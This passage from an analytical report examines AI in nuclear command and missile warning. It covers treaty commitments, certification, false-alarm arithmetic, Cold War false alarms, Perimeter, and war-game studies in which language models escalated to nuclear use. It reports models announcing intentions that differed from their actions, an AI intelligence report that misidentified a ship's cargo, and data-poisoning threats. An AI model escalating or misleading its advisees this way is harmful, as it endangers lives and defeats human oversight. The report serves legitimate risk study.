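The 75 members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also took up the subject at their first review conference, held in New York in the week to 4 December 2026. The treaty has been in force since January 2021 and bans its members from having nuclear weapons. Another 26 countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty attended the conference, along with 46 observers, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states did.

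In their declaration, the members warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and early warning systems could increase the risks of nuclear weapons, and they called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations*. The declaration explicitly names early warning systems, while the British-French wording leaves governments to judge whether a warning system is critical to informing a decision. But none of the countries that agreed to the declaration has a nuclear warning system it could apply to.

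Mexico, the lead sponsor of resolution 80/23, had warned about the speed of AI a few days earlier. Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at its UN mission, told a forum before the conference that fast AI processing could leave less time to deliberate and to calm a crisis, as Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*. Fausto acknowledged that AI might also identify threats more accurately. His warning applied to military responses in general, not only to the nuclear systems in Mexico's resolution.

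### Certifying equipment and assessing AI

Armed forces use certification to judge whether a particular program is safe enough to use, which promises about human control do not establish. The procedure is older than those promises. The US Air Force must certify aircraft, missiles and their software before crews may use them with nuclear weapons, and it also certifies the units that do so. Reviewers check designs against standards meant to prevent accidental detonations, unauthorised launches and theft. In October 2023, the Air Force certified the F-35A fighter to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb, after more than ten years of work.

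This approach fits software with programmed rules, because reviewers can approve one version and examine any later change. A learned model is harder to certify because reviewers cannot read its parameters as rules. Retraining also changes those parameters, so approving one version gives little assurance about the next. Developers changed Maven every 90 days while improving it during Army exercises. A model used in a nuclear system could be frozen after approval, but it would then become outdated as opponents built new missiles and decoys.

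Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a common assessment for AI in NC3 and in the care of the nuclear stockpile. The memo distinguishes between uses by their stakes. A model that predicts how warheads age could leak secret data but poses little operational risk, while early warning and advice to leaders need much stricter review. It describes three sets of tests:

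- Evaluators would measure how often a model produces false statements, using data close to what it would meet in service.
- They would put the model in front of operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether automation bias sets in.
- They would attack the model and its operators together, for example with corrupted training data or inputs designed to mislead it.

One weakness in the official promises is that a person can remain in the loop and still approve everything the machine suggests. The tests with tired operators would address this, since only an experiment with people would show how often it happens. The tests for false statements are less complete because they suit language models, but a missile-warning model needs separate measurements of false alarms and missed detections.

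Several agencies, including Strategic Command and DARPA, would write the assessment together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office would then apply it. The memo would also give DARPA and the AI office a role in the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates nuclear programmes between the Pentagon and the Department of Energy.

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes the AI office because it already tests and evaluates algorithms. But the head of that office also oversees Maven and has promoted its wider use. An office responsible for both adoption and safety might be slow to reject a system, so the proposal would be stronger if an outside body had the final say.

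### Which categories the promises cover

The table below compares the main commitments and proposals with the classification, and treats the launch decision separately from the rest of NC3. "Partly" means the answer depends on how a government interprets the wording.

| Commitment or proposal | Launch decision | Rest of NC3 | Nuclear delivery vehicles | Software elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
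| United States, United Kingdom and France, 2022 and 2025 | Yes | Partly: actions critical to informing or executing the decision | Partly: if launching or steering the vehicle counts as executing | No |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Yes | Partly, in the same words | Partly, in the same words | General principles for military AI |
| US defence act for 2025, principle of positive human action | Carrying it out | Partly: orders but not warning | Partly | No |
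| India, 2025 and 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ban treaty declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes, including early warning | No | No |
| Pakistan's proposals to the UN | Yes | Ban on AI attacks against it | No | Restraint on AI that could initiate pre-emptive strikes |

No commitment deals specifically with delivery vehicles. A government could order the launch of a nuclear-armed underwater drone, let software steer it for days and still maintain that a person had decided to use it. The British-French wording might require human involvement until the weapon reaches its target, but none of the three governments that use this wording appears to have said that it does.

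The gap is wider for software outside nuclear forces. A government could keep every nuclear promise in the table while using machine learning to track an opponent's submarines or choose targets near its missile bases. The general principles that states have endorsed for military AI offer some protection, since better testing and clear responsibility would reduce mistakes of any kind. But many of them rely on compliance with the laws of war, which would not be enough here because a missile-warning radar can be a lawful military target and attacking it could still lead to a nuclear response.

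China's 2021 position paper on military AI extends to conventional forces. According to Su and colleagues, China declared that states should never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. This rule concerns a government's intentions, but inadvertent escalation can occur when neither side intends a nuclear war. Su and colleagues recommend more specific limits on how far, and for what purposes, states may build AI into nuclear and related systems. They also want governments to discuss conventional AI that could help missiles find mobile nuclear launchers.

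Governments probably limit their promises to the launch decision because few leaders want to give that decision to a machine anyway. Limits on using machine learning to find submarines or draw up target lists would take away a military advantage, and an opponent would have difficulty checking compliance.

Pakistan wants to negotiate its proposals in the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked forum in Geneva. The conference decides by consensus, so any member, including India, Russia and the United States, could block them. Pakistan has used that rule for years to hold up talks on a treaty to end production of material for nuclear weapons.

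## Direct effects: machine learning in nuclear networks and missile warning

Most official promises cover only the launch decision, leaving governments free to use machine learning in the networks that inform it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far governments have done so, because nuclear-armed states keep these networks secret and writing about them uses "AI" loosely.

### What is in use and what is planned

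In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who once ran Project Maven, wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. But *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a workshop of 30 officials and experts, reported broad agreement that these systems already used AI, mainly in early warning and signals processing.

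The two accounts differ largely over what counts as AI. The workshop report describes the software now in use as "classic" AI, which follows programmed rules, for example to combine warning data from several command centres. It says the United States is probably exploring machine learning as well. Shanahan seems to use "AI" to mean only machine learning, and he may be right about its present use.

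His claim about intentions is harder to defend. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use machine learning to speed up human decisions, and spoke of opportunities to adopt it in the nuclear systems architecture. That month Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at the command that runs US bombers and land-based missiles, said AI had to be part of the next generation of NC3 (Trevithick, 2025, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*).

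Network defence is the clearest case of recent progress inside NC3. In June 2026 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear operations were a lower priority than the Pentagon's other uses of AI, but that work continued on NC3 cybersecurity. This kind of software typically learns a network's normal traffic and flags anything unusual, such as a maintenance terminal that starts contacting a new server at night. An analyst then checks whether the cause is an intruder or an engineer working late. False alarms waste the analyst's time, but an intruder that the software misses might reach the warning data.

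NORAD's Pathfinder software is a less certain case. Mishra and Reiner describe how it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, which were once kept separate, so that operators can assess threats faster. But NORAD also watches for aircraft and cruise missiles, so its use of Pathfinder does not prove that machine learning helps to judge a ballistic missile attack.

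The weapons laboratories use machine learning in their work on the nuclear stockpile. They turned to computer simulation to assess ageing warheads after the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. These simulations are slow, but a model trained on many of them can quickly approximate a new one. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for the three laboratories to share. Shanahan expects AI to be highly valuable in warhead design and safety, with little risk. Although this software is used for work on nuclear warheads, its effect counts as indirect because it does not carry orders or run on a missile.

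Other projects are still plans. Maintenance data for the Air Force's Minuteman III missiles is scattered across 60 disconnected systems, and the Air Force wants a single AI interface for it, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*. Neuman would like software to choose the fastest and safest path for a message from the president to the forces, because an operator cannot tell which of many routes an enemy has compromised. Much of NC3 is too old to run such software, according to the workshop report, so both projects would have to wait for new equipment if they depend on those older parts.

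There is less evidence from other countries. According to SIPRI (2024), India plans 50 surveillance satellites with AI and is studying deep learning for radar, and Russia is reportedly developing an AI control system for its S-500 air defences. None of this shows that either country uses a learned model in nuclear warning.

### From a heat source to an assessment

Missile warning starts with sensor data. An infrared satellite repeatedly measures the brightness of each small patch of the Earth. Missile exhaust is bright, but so are fires, gas flares and sunlight glinting off clouds, and a faulty detector can also produce a bright spot. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests using a model to learn how each detector normally behaves and flag one whose readings drift away from its neighbours'. This is probably among the safer uses in missile warning, since faults are common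 enough for a model to learn from. However, if the model wrongly flagged a working sensor, operators might disregard its report of a real launch.

The next step is detection, in which software determines whether a bright patch is unusual enough to report. Radars of the 1950s already used automatic filtering to find missiles among cluttered echoes, and by the 1970s US satellites used automated recognition of infrared signatures, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026). A programmed detector subtracts the expected brightness and reports whatever remains above a threshold. A learned detector could predict the background more closely by accounting for season, cloud and the angle of the sun, so engineers could lower the threshold to catch fainter missiles without adding false alarms.

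The third step is classification, in which software compares the event with known missiles, for example by how the brightness rises and falls as each rocket stage burns. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. The US Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in clutter.

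Such a model usually produces a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.99 means a 99 per cent chance that the object is a missile only if developers have checked the scores against real outcomes and the events in service resemble those used in that check. Even a correct label does not show whether the missile is part of an attack or on a test flight.

A second sensor then has to confirm the event. For the United States this is normally a ground radar, which detects the missile only after it rises above the horizon. Fusion software has to match the satellite's heat source with the radar's track, which is difficult when many objects fly close together or some are decoys. Learned models might match them better than fixed rules, and the Pentagon is looking for software that can.

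In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited bids for a system to combine radar, satellite, video and intelligence data on space and missile threats. The notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two. The system would send alerts with confidence scores to people or directly to other machines. The notice allows a range of arrangements, from an analyst approving each step to full automation.

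The notice does not restrict the software to nuclear warning, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) discusses it mainly as an aid for missile defence crews, who must decide within moments where to use scarce interceptors. Automation is easier to justify there because wasting an interceptor on a false alarm is tolerable. The same false alarm could be far more dangerous if it also reached the officers who advise the president on retaliation.

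The notice requires the software to record where its data came from, which would be especially useful in nuclear warning. A fused score of 0.98 could mean that two sensors' readings agreed, or that one sensor gave a high-confidence detection and the other detected nothing, and an officer needs to know which.

In the last step, people assess the warning in conference calls that can lead to the president. They can consider information that the sensors don't provide, such as whether Russia has announced a test or whether a crisis is under way. Agahi doubts that AI systems would have enough of this political and military context to judge whether a launch is a threat.

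### Training data on attacks

Warning models have no data from a real nuclear attack to train on. Satellites have recorded other launches, including many of shorter-range missiles in Ukraine and Iran, but these would poorly represent a nuclear attack. In a large attack, hundreds of long-range missiles might be launched at once while the attacker jammed radars, released decoys and broke into the warning networks. Hays's scenario of a Russian first strike begins with months of cyber attacks, including attempts to corrupt the training data for American models.

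The rarity of attacks also distorts training. If one event in ten million is an attack, a program that labels every event "no attack" is right 99.99999 per cent of the time. An algorithm that only maximises accuracy would therefore learn almost nothing about attacks. Developers can correct for this by giving more weight to examples of attacks, but those examples have to come from simulation.

A model trained on simulated attacks learns their designers' guesses about the enemy's plans. If the designers assume that Russia would fire its silo-based missiles first, the model may give a low score to an attack that starts with submarines. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop had a similar worry about war-planning software, which they thought should rest on ground truth instead of theory.

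Developers can now partly ease the shortage of data by adapting a large pre-trained model to a special task, which SIPRI points out takes much less data than training one from scratch. This newer approach could help with a missile that satellites have seen in only a few tests, but it would not show how the model behaves in an attack unlike any test.

The same limit applies to testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers need about 3,000 harmless events with no false alarms. At 1,000 events a year, that takes three years. To show with the same confidence that the model detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, they would need about 300 attacks with no misses. Testers can use missile tests as a substitute, but the result applies to real attacks only to the extent that they resemble the tests.

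### Why nearly every alarm would be false

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much a warning system can gain from better software. Suppose a sensor registers 1,000 events a year that might be attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It detects practically every real attack, and the chance that any one event is an attack is one in ten million.

The system then produces about one false alarm a year. The chance that a given alarm is real equals the chance of an attack divided by the combined chance of an attack and a false alarm, or 0.0000001 ÷ (0.0000001 + 0.001), which is about one in 10,000. An officer who heard that the sensor was "99.9 per cent accurate" might easily assume that an alarm was almost certainly real.

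With a second sensor of the same quality, the system can count only events that set off both. If the sensors' errors are independent, both will misjudge about one in a million harmless events, and about 9 per cent of joint alarms will be real. But if the second sensor repeats half of the first one's errors, only about 0.02 per cent of joint alarms will be real, which is barely better than one sensor alone. The last two rows of the table show the results if machine learning made each sensor ten times less prone to false alarms.

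| Arrangement | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 a year | 0.01% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 1 in 1,000 years | 9% |
| Two sensors, half of the errors shared | 1 in 2 years | 0.02% |
| Two improved sensors with independent errors | 1 in 100,000 years | 91% |
| Two improved sensors, half of the errors shared | 1 in 20 years | 0.2% |

Independence between sensors matters more here than accuracy. A joint alarm from two ordinary sensors with separate errors is far more likely to be real than one from two improved sensors that share half their errors. If the ordinary sensors shared even one error in a hundred, the chance that a joint alarm was real would drop from 9 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

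Shared flaws in software could therefore remove the independence of satellite and radar warnings, even though the sensors are physically separate. Two models may fail together because the same contractor built them, or because they were trained on the same simulated attacks or started from the same pre-trained model. A fusion model that uses the satellite's report to interpret a faint radar echo can also make the radar appear to confirm the satellite's report. Separate teams and training data would help, as would using programmed rules instead of machine learning for one of the two sensors.

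The result also depends heavily on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows. A rate of one attack per ten million events means one attack in 10,000 years, which may be optimistic. At one attack a century, about 1 per cent of single-sensor alarms would be real. In a severe crisis, an officer might put the chance at one in 1,000 for each event, and a single alarm would then be as likely to be real as false. The sensor is the same in each case. A leader who wrongly believes that an attack is coming will therefore find a false alarm convincing, however good the software is.

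### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Real Cold War systems produced more alarms than the example. In a Senate report of October 1980, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted about 150 false alarms in 18 months that officers had to assess as possible attacks. Four led to a higher state of alert. The best-known false alarms had quite different causes.

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the US bomber and missile force showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system by mistake. Most accounts call this the training tape incident. Officers held a threat assessment conference and checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had seen no missiles. Within about six minutes they concluded that the attack was not real. Fighters had already taken off, and the president's emergency command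 aircraft had left without the president. Hays notes that the officers never moved on to a missile attack conference, the later call that coordinates a response.

Early on 3 June 1980, displays at the bomber and missile headquarters showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then many more. The numbers kept changing and did not match those at the Pentagon. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the sensors, which again showed no missiles. The fault returned three days later. Engineers traced it to a failed 46-cent computer chip in a communications device. The device continually sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

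The third alarm came from a new Soviet satellite system, which reported just after midnight on 26 September 1983 that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. He explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

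Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation whatever he said. But the alarm came when Soviet relations with the United States were at one of their lowest points. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

Only the 1983 alarm came from misinterpreted sensor data, the kind of error that better classification could fix. The US Space Force hopes AI will help distinguish missiles from solar reflections. But the Soviet system was new, so a model trained on its short record would have had few or no examples of such reflections and might have made the same mistake with a higher confidence score.

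Machine learning could have made the 1979 alarm worse. The false data were a simulated attack, and a classifier trained on simulated attacks would have rated them a very close match. In 1980 the sensors worked properly, and the fault was in a later stage of the system. A model that monitored the messages might have detected that the missile counts were fluctuating and differed between headquarters. An ordinary error-checking code might also have detected the fault, at much lower cost.

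In both American cases, the officers found the error by checking with the sensor sites, which did not depend on the faulty equipment. A modern warning system could keep that safeguard by letting officers see the original satellite and radar data alongside the model's result.

Petrov's reasoning is less reassuring as a general rule. He doubted the alarm partly because five missiles made no sense as the start of a war, context that a classifier would probably not have used. But some strategists now worry about limited nuclear strikes, and an officer who dismissed every small attack as implausible could miss a real one. Three alarms are also too small and selective a sample to show that people would catch the next error.

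### More time or false confidence

Hays sets out the main argument for machine learning in missile warning. If machine learning made the data clearer and more certain, officials could hold longer conferences with more people before deciding. In Bruce Blair's timeline, a model that cut the warning teams' first assessment from three minutes to one might give the president nine minutes to deliberate instead of about seven.

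Software cannot save much more time than that, because radar confirmation would still have to wait for the missile to rise above the horizon. The larger benefit would come from correctly attributing false alarms to sunlight or a faulty detector before they reached a conference.

Predicting a launch could provide hours or days of warning. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the United States is increasingly building AI into systems meant to make such predictions, as part of efforts to stop missiles "left of launch", or before they are launched. Mishra and Reiner describe similar software that looks for early signs of danger in how a rival deploys its nuclear forces.

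Using machine learning to predict an attack before any launch would give the most warning time, but on the weakest evidence. A country that moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons may be preparing to attack, holding an exercise or protecting the missiles from an attack it fears. Radar could not confirm the prediction, because no missile would have been launched yet. A government that trusted the prediction might use the extra hours to strike first.

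Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions, leaving leaders with less time than before. They also noted that governments can create decision time by other means, perhaps with less risk. Sturdier communications would be one example. These participants added that the United States has no agreed way to compare such means with AI.

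Shanahan's chief concern is that AI spread across nuclear networks and the systems around them could make leaders too confident in wrong information, especially if errors pass from one model to the next and people under stress trust the machines too readily. In the calculation above, for example, if two sensors are each 99.9 per cent accurate and share half of their errors, a display could truthfully report that they agreed on an attack when the chance of a real one was one in 5,000.

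Officers who favour AI in nuclear command, control and communications propose keeping a human in the loop as the remedy. Neuman says a person must be there because AI is only as good as its data, and nobody could trust the output if the data were corrupted. That is a reason to involve a person, but an officer who sees only the model's result could no more detect the corruption than the model could.

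Published testing rules do not close this gap. Strategic Command's 2020 instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems rates the radio links between command aircraft and missile silos as fully satisfactory if they work 99 per cent of the time and unacceptable if they work less than 96 per cent of the time. According to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), AI-enabled command systems will need measures that this framework lacks, such as the reliability of their algorithms. If newer rules exist, they are not public.

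Neither side has published measurements from a working nuclear warning system. The claim about time is most convincing for models that remove known kinds of false alarm, because engineers have many examples of these and can count the errors. The warning about false confidence is more convincing for models used to identify an attack, because nobody can test them on a real one.

This suggests using a learned model to cast doubt on an alarm, but not to raise one by itself or make one look more certain. Doing so would increase the risk of dismissing a real attack. A country with a secure second-strike capability can accept more of that risk. The choice is harder for a country that fears losing most of its weapons on the ground, or for neighbours such as India and Pakistan, whose missiles may arrive before a second sensor can confirm them.

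## Direct effects: advice to leaders, automated launch and autonomous delivery

After a missile alarm passes every technical check, a leader must still decide how to respond. Machine learning could shape the advice that leader receives, launch weapons without a new human decision, or steer a weapon after launch. Its use for advice is closest to current practice, since US staff officers already use language models to summarise intelligence and draft courses of action.

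### How a model could advise a leader

In a crisis, staff must condense many intelligence reports, diplomatic messages and news stories into a short briefing. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a large language model could summarise documents, predict an opponent's moves and suggest options to a commander.

A model can affect a nuclear decision without having any authority over weapons. If its summary omits Russia's announcement of a missile test, a launch looks more like an attack. If it lists four military responses and leaves out waiting, the president may not think to ask about it. In Bruce Blair's timeline of a missile attack, the head of Strategic Command has about one minute to brief the president, which is too little time to check the original reports. In a slower crisis, advisers could check the reports, and a model might help them find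 evidence they had overlooked.

The Soviet Union tried computer advice of this kind before modern machine learning. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet program built to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing view that the United States was aggressive. The biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

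In a possible recent case, an AI-generated US intelligence report wrongly placed nuclear weapon components on a Chinese ship, according to a September 2026 CNN story summarised in Kronen Zeitung's *Atomwaffenausgaben steigen, KI verschärft Risiken*. The software had combined public and secret information and misidentified the cargo. US troops were already preparing to board when someone noticed the mistake, and commanders called off the operation. Boarding a ship is not a nuclear decision, so the effect would count as indirect, but a false statement could reach a nuclear briefing in the same way.

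Repeated summaries can make such an error harder to see. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical military exercise that includes an invented missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. If the exercise label is lost along the way, an officer sees three consistent documents that all come from one fictional event, so their agreement is not evidence that the strike happened.

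### Payne's simulated crises

Researchers have studied language models' strategic choices mainly by having them play national leaders. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models that are now long out of date. All five escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against itself. The models led two invented states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army.

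On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action at the same time as its opponent. The action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

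The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also included accidents. Each action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into one up to three steps higher, and only the side responsible knew it was unintended.

Two different results from these games both came to 95 per cent, which helps to explain the confusion in the press.

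| Result | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Games in which at least one side signalled nuclear use, for example by announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration |
| 95% (20 of 21) | Games in which both sides did so |
| 95% (20 of 21) | Games with an action at or above "Limited Nuclear Use", a tactical strike on a military target |
| 76% (16 of 21) | Games with an action at or above "Strategic Nuclear Threat", a threat against major cities |
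| Three occasions | Full strategic nuclear war |

King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the figure for signalling in its headline and the figure for tactical strikes in a quotation from Payne. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one tactical detonation in 20 of the 21 games.

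Even that may be too many. Two of the actions ranked above "Limited Nuclear Use" are threats, and Payne mentions three occasions on which a state threatened strategic attack without nuclear weapons having been used in the game. If these occasions were in three separate games that never had a nuclear strike, the number of games with a detonation would be 17, or 81 per cent. The 76 per cent figure mostly reflects threats to destroy cities rather than their destruction.

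Only one of the three strategic wars was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a game. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower action, a final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum.

### Deadlines, goals and rules

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. The highest level of escalation it typically reached was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward in open-ended games and threatening the opponent's cities in games with deadlines. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that the alternative to a nuclear strike was "certain strategic defeat".

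The deadline may not explain all of this change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, players were told that the opponent was about to launch and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that defeat would end the regime and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

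The models never chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. The rules make this less surprising, because a concession would normally mean losing territory and the victory conditions did not include deaths. A human leader might accept losing a province to save a capital, but a player in this game had little reason to do so.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got quite different results from a game with free-form moves. Models playing two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When Red had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson played each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the goals or the models themselves caused the escalation.

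Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer works explain how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts only in private meetings that are missing from the training data. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since a model could learn the logic of threats from books and apply it only when told to win.

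Armed forces might use models for forecasting, which Payne's games also tested. The models' predictions were often close, but they could fail badly near a deadline. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces, because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened, but GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes.

### What the games say about military use

In a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used single questions instead of games. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked every version of each question five times. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers on escalation were a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of these answers.

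Payne's rate is higher partly because he counts games, while Jensen and colleagues count individual answers. An average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns, or roughly 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game's rules and from each side escalating in response to the other.

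For military users, the inconsistency of the answers may matter more than their average. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of the difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines. But a US planner who used a model to predict North Korea's behaviour might expect nuclear threats too readily.

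Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers. They cite an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That simulation had no nuclear options, so it does not show whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than Payne's models did.

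Such tests are a good way to find faults in a model before a defence ministry relies on it, particularly if the ministry tests the version it will use, with its own documents and instructions. They cannot show how likely the model is to cause a nuclear war, because in the tests the model makes the decision. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving chatbots control of missile silos but that they already advise human strategists. Measuring the influence of that advice would require an experiment in which officers faced the same crisis with and without it. Jensen and colleagues call for research on this kind of interaction.

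### Perimeter and automated retaliation

An automated launch system could, once switched on, fire nuclear weapons without any further human action. The Soviet Union came close to this during the Cold War with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked after someone had switched it on:

1. Sensors measuring radiation, ground tremors and air pressure looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
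2. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
3. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too and gave launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter semi-automated because the last step still involved a person. The logic they describe needs only fixed rules, not machine learning. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

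Perimeter could in theory make a leader less likely to launch on a false alarm. Suppose an alarm has a 9 per cent chance of being real, as in the earlier example of two independent sensors. Launching at once then carries a 91 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war because of a false alarm, while waiting carries a 9 per cent chance that the leader will be killed before ordering retaliation. With Perimeter switched on, retaliation no longer depends on the leader's survival, so the leader has less reason to launch immediately.

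Perimeter protects the order to retaliate but not the missiles, so the argument for such a system is strongest when a state's submarines or mobile missiles are safe but its command system is vulnerable.

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. They worried that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones would leave too little time to respond before an attack destroyed the command system. Few experts have agreed. Even scholars who are optimistic about AI in nuclear forces generally want a person to decide whether to launch.

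The risk that an automated launch system will be wrong, which is the usual objection to it, depends on what triggers the system. Perimeter required both an explosion and a loss of communications with Moscow, so sunlight on clouds could not have set it off. But a terrorist bomb or a limited strike would have met both conditions if it also cut those communications. The official in the bunker would then have had launch authority but very little information about what had happened. A learned model that interpreted the sensor data might recognise more kinds of attack than fixed rules could, but, like warning models, it would lack real examples to learn from.

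An opponent could also hack an automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which some teams could exploit a cyber weakness in the other side's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of those teams launched a nuclear attack. A system meant to guarantee retaliation could therefore make an attack more likely if the opponent thought it could switch the system off.

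A state can also prepare to retaliate after the loss of its leader by giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, which requires no automation. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this for some circumstances. An officer might misuse the authority, but can also notice that a situation makes no sense. For a state with submarines at sea, advance authority would probably provide most of the benefit of automation with less risk of a launch by mistake.

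### Automated threats and the survey experiments

Perimeter was built for retaliation, but a government could also use automation to threaten. A threat to attack another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably bring a nuclear attack in return. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such standoffs to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other must swerve or crash.

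Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automated launch could work like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. A computer programmed to fire when an enemy crosses a line will do so regardless of the consequences, unless its programmer has accounted for them. They tested the idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030.

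Everyone first read that President Putin had publicly warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear response. In some versions, people would decide whether to launch. In others, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected the missiles or aircraft. These versions also said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. The table compares the automated threats with the explicit threats that left the decision to people.

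| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line | Belief that Russia would use them by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
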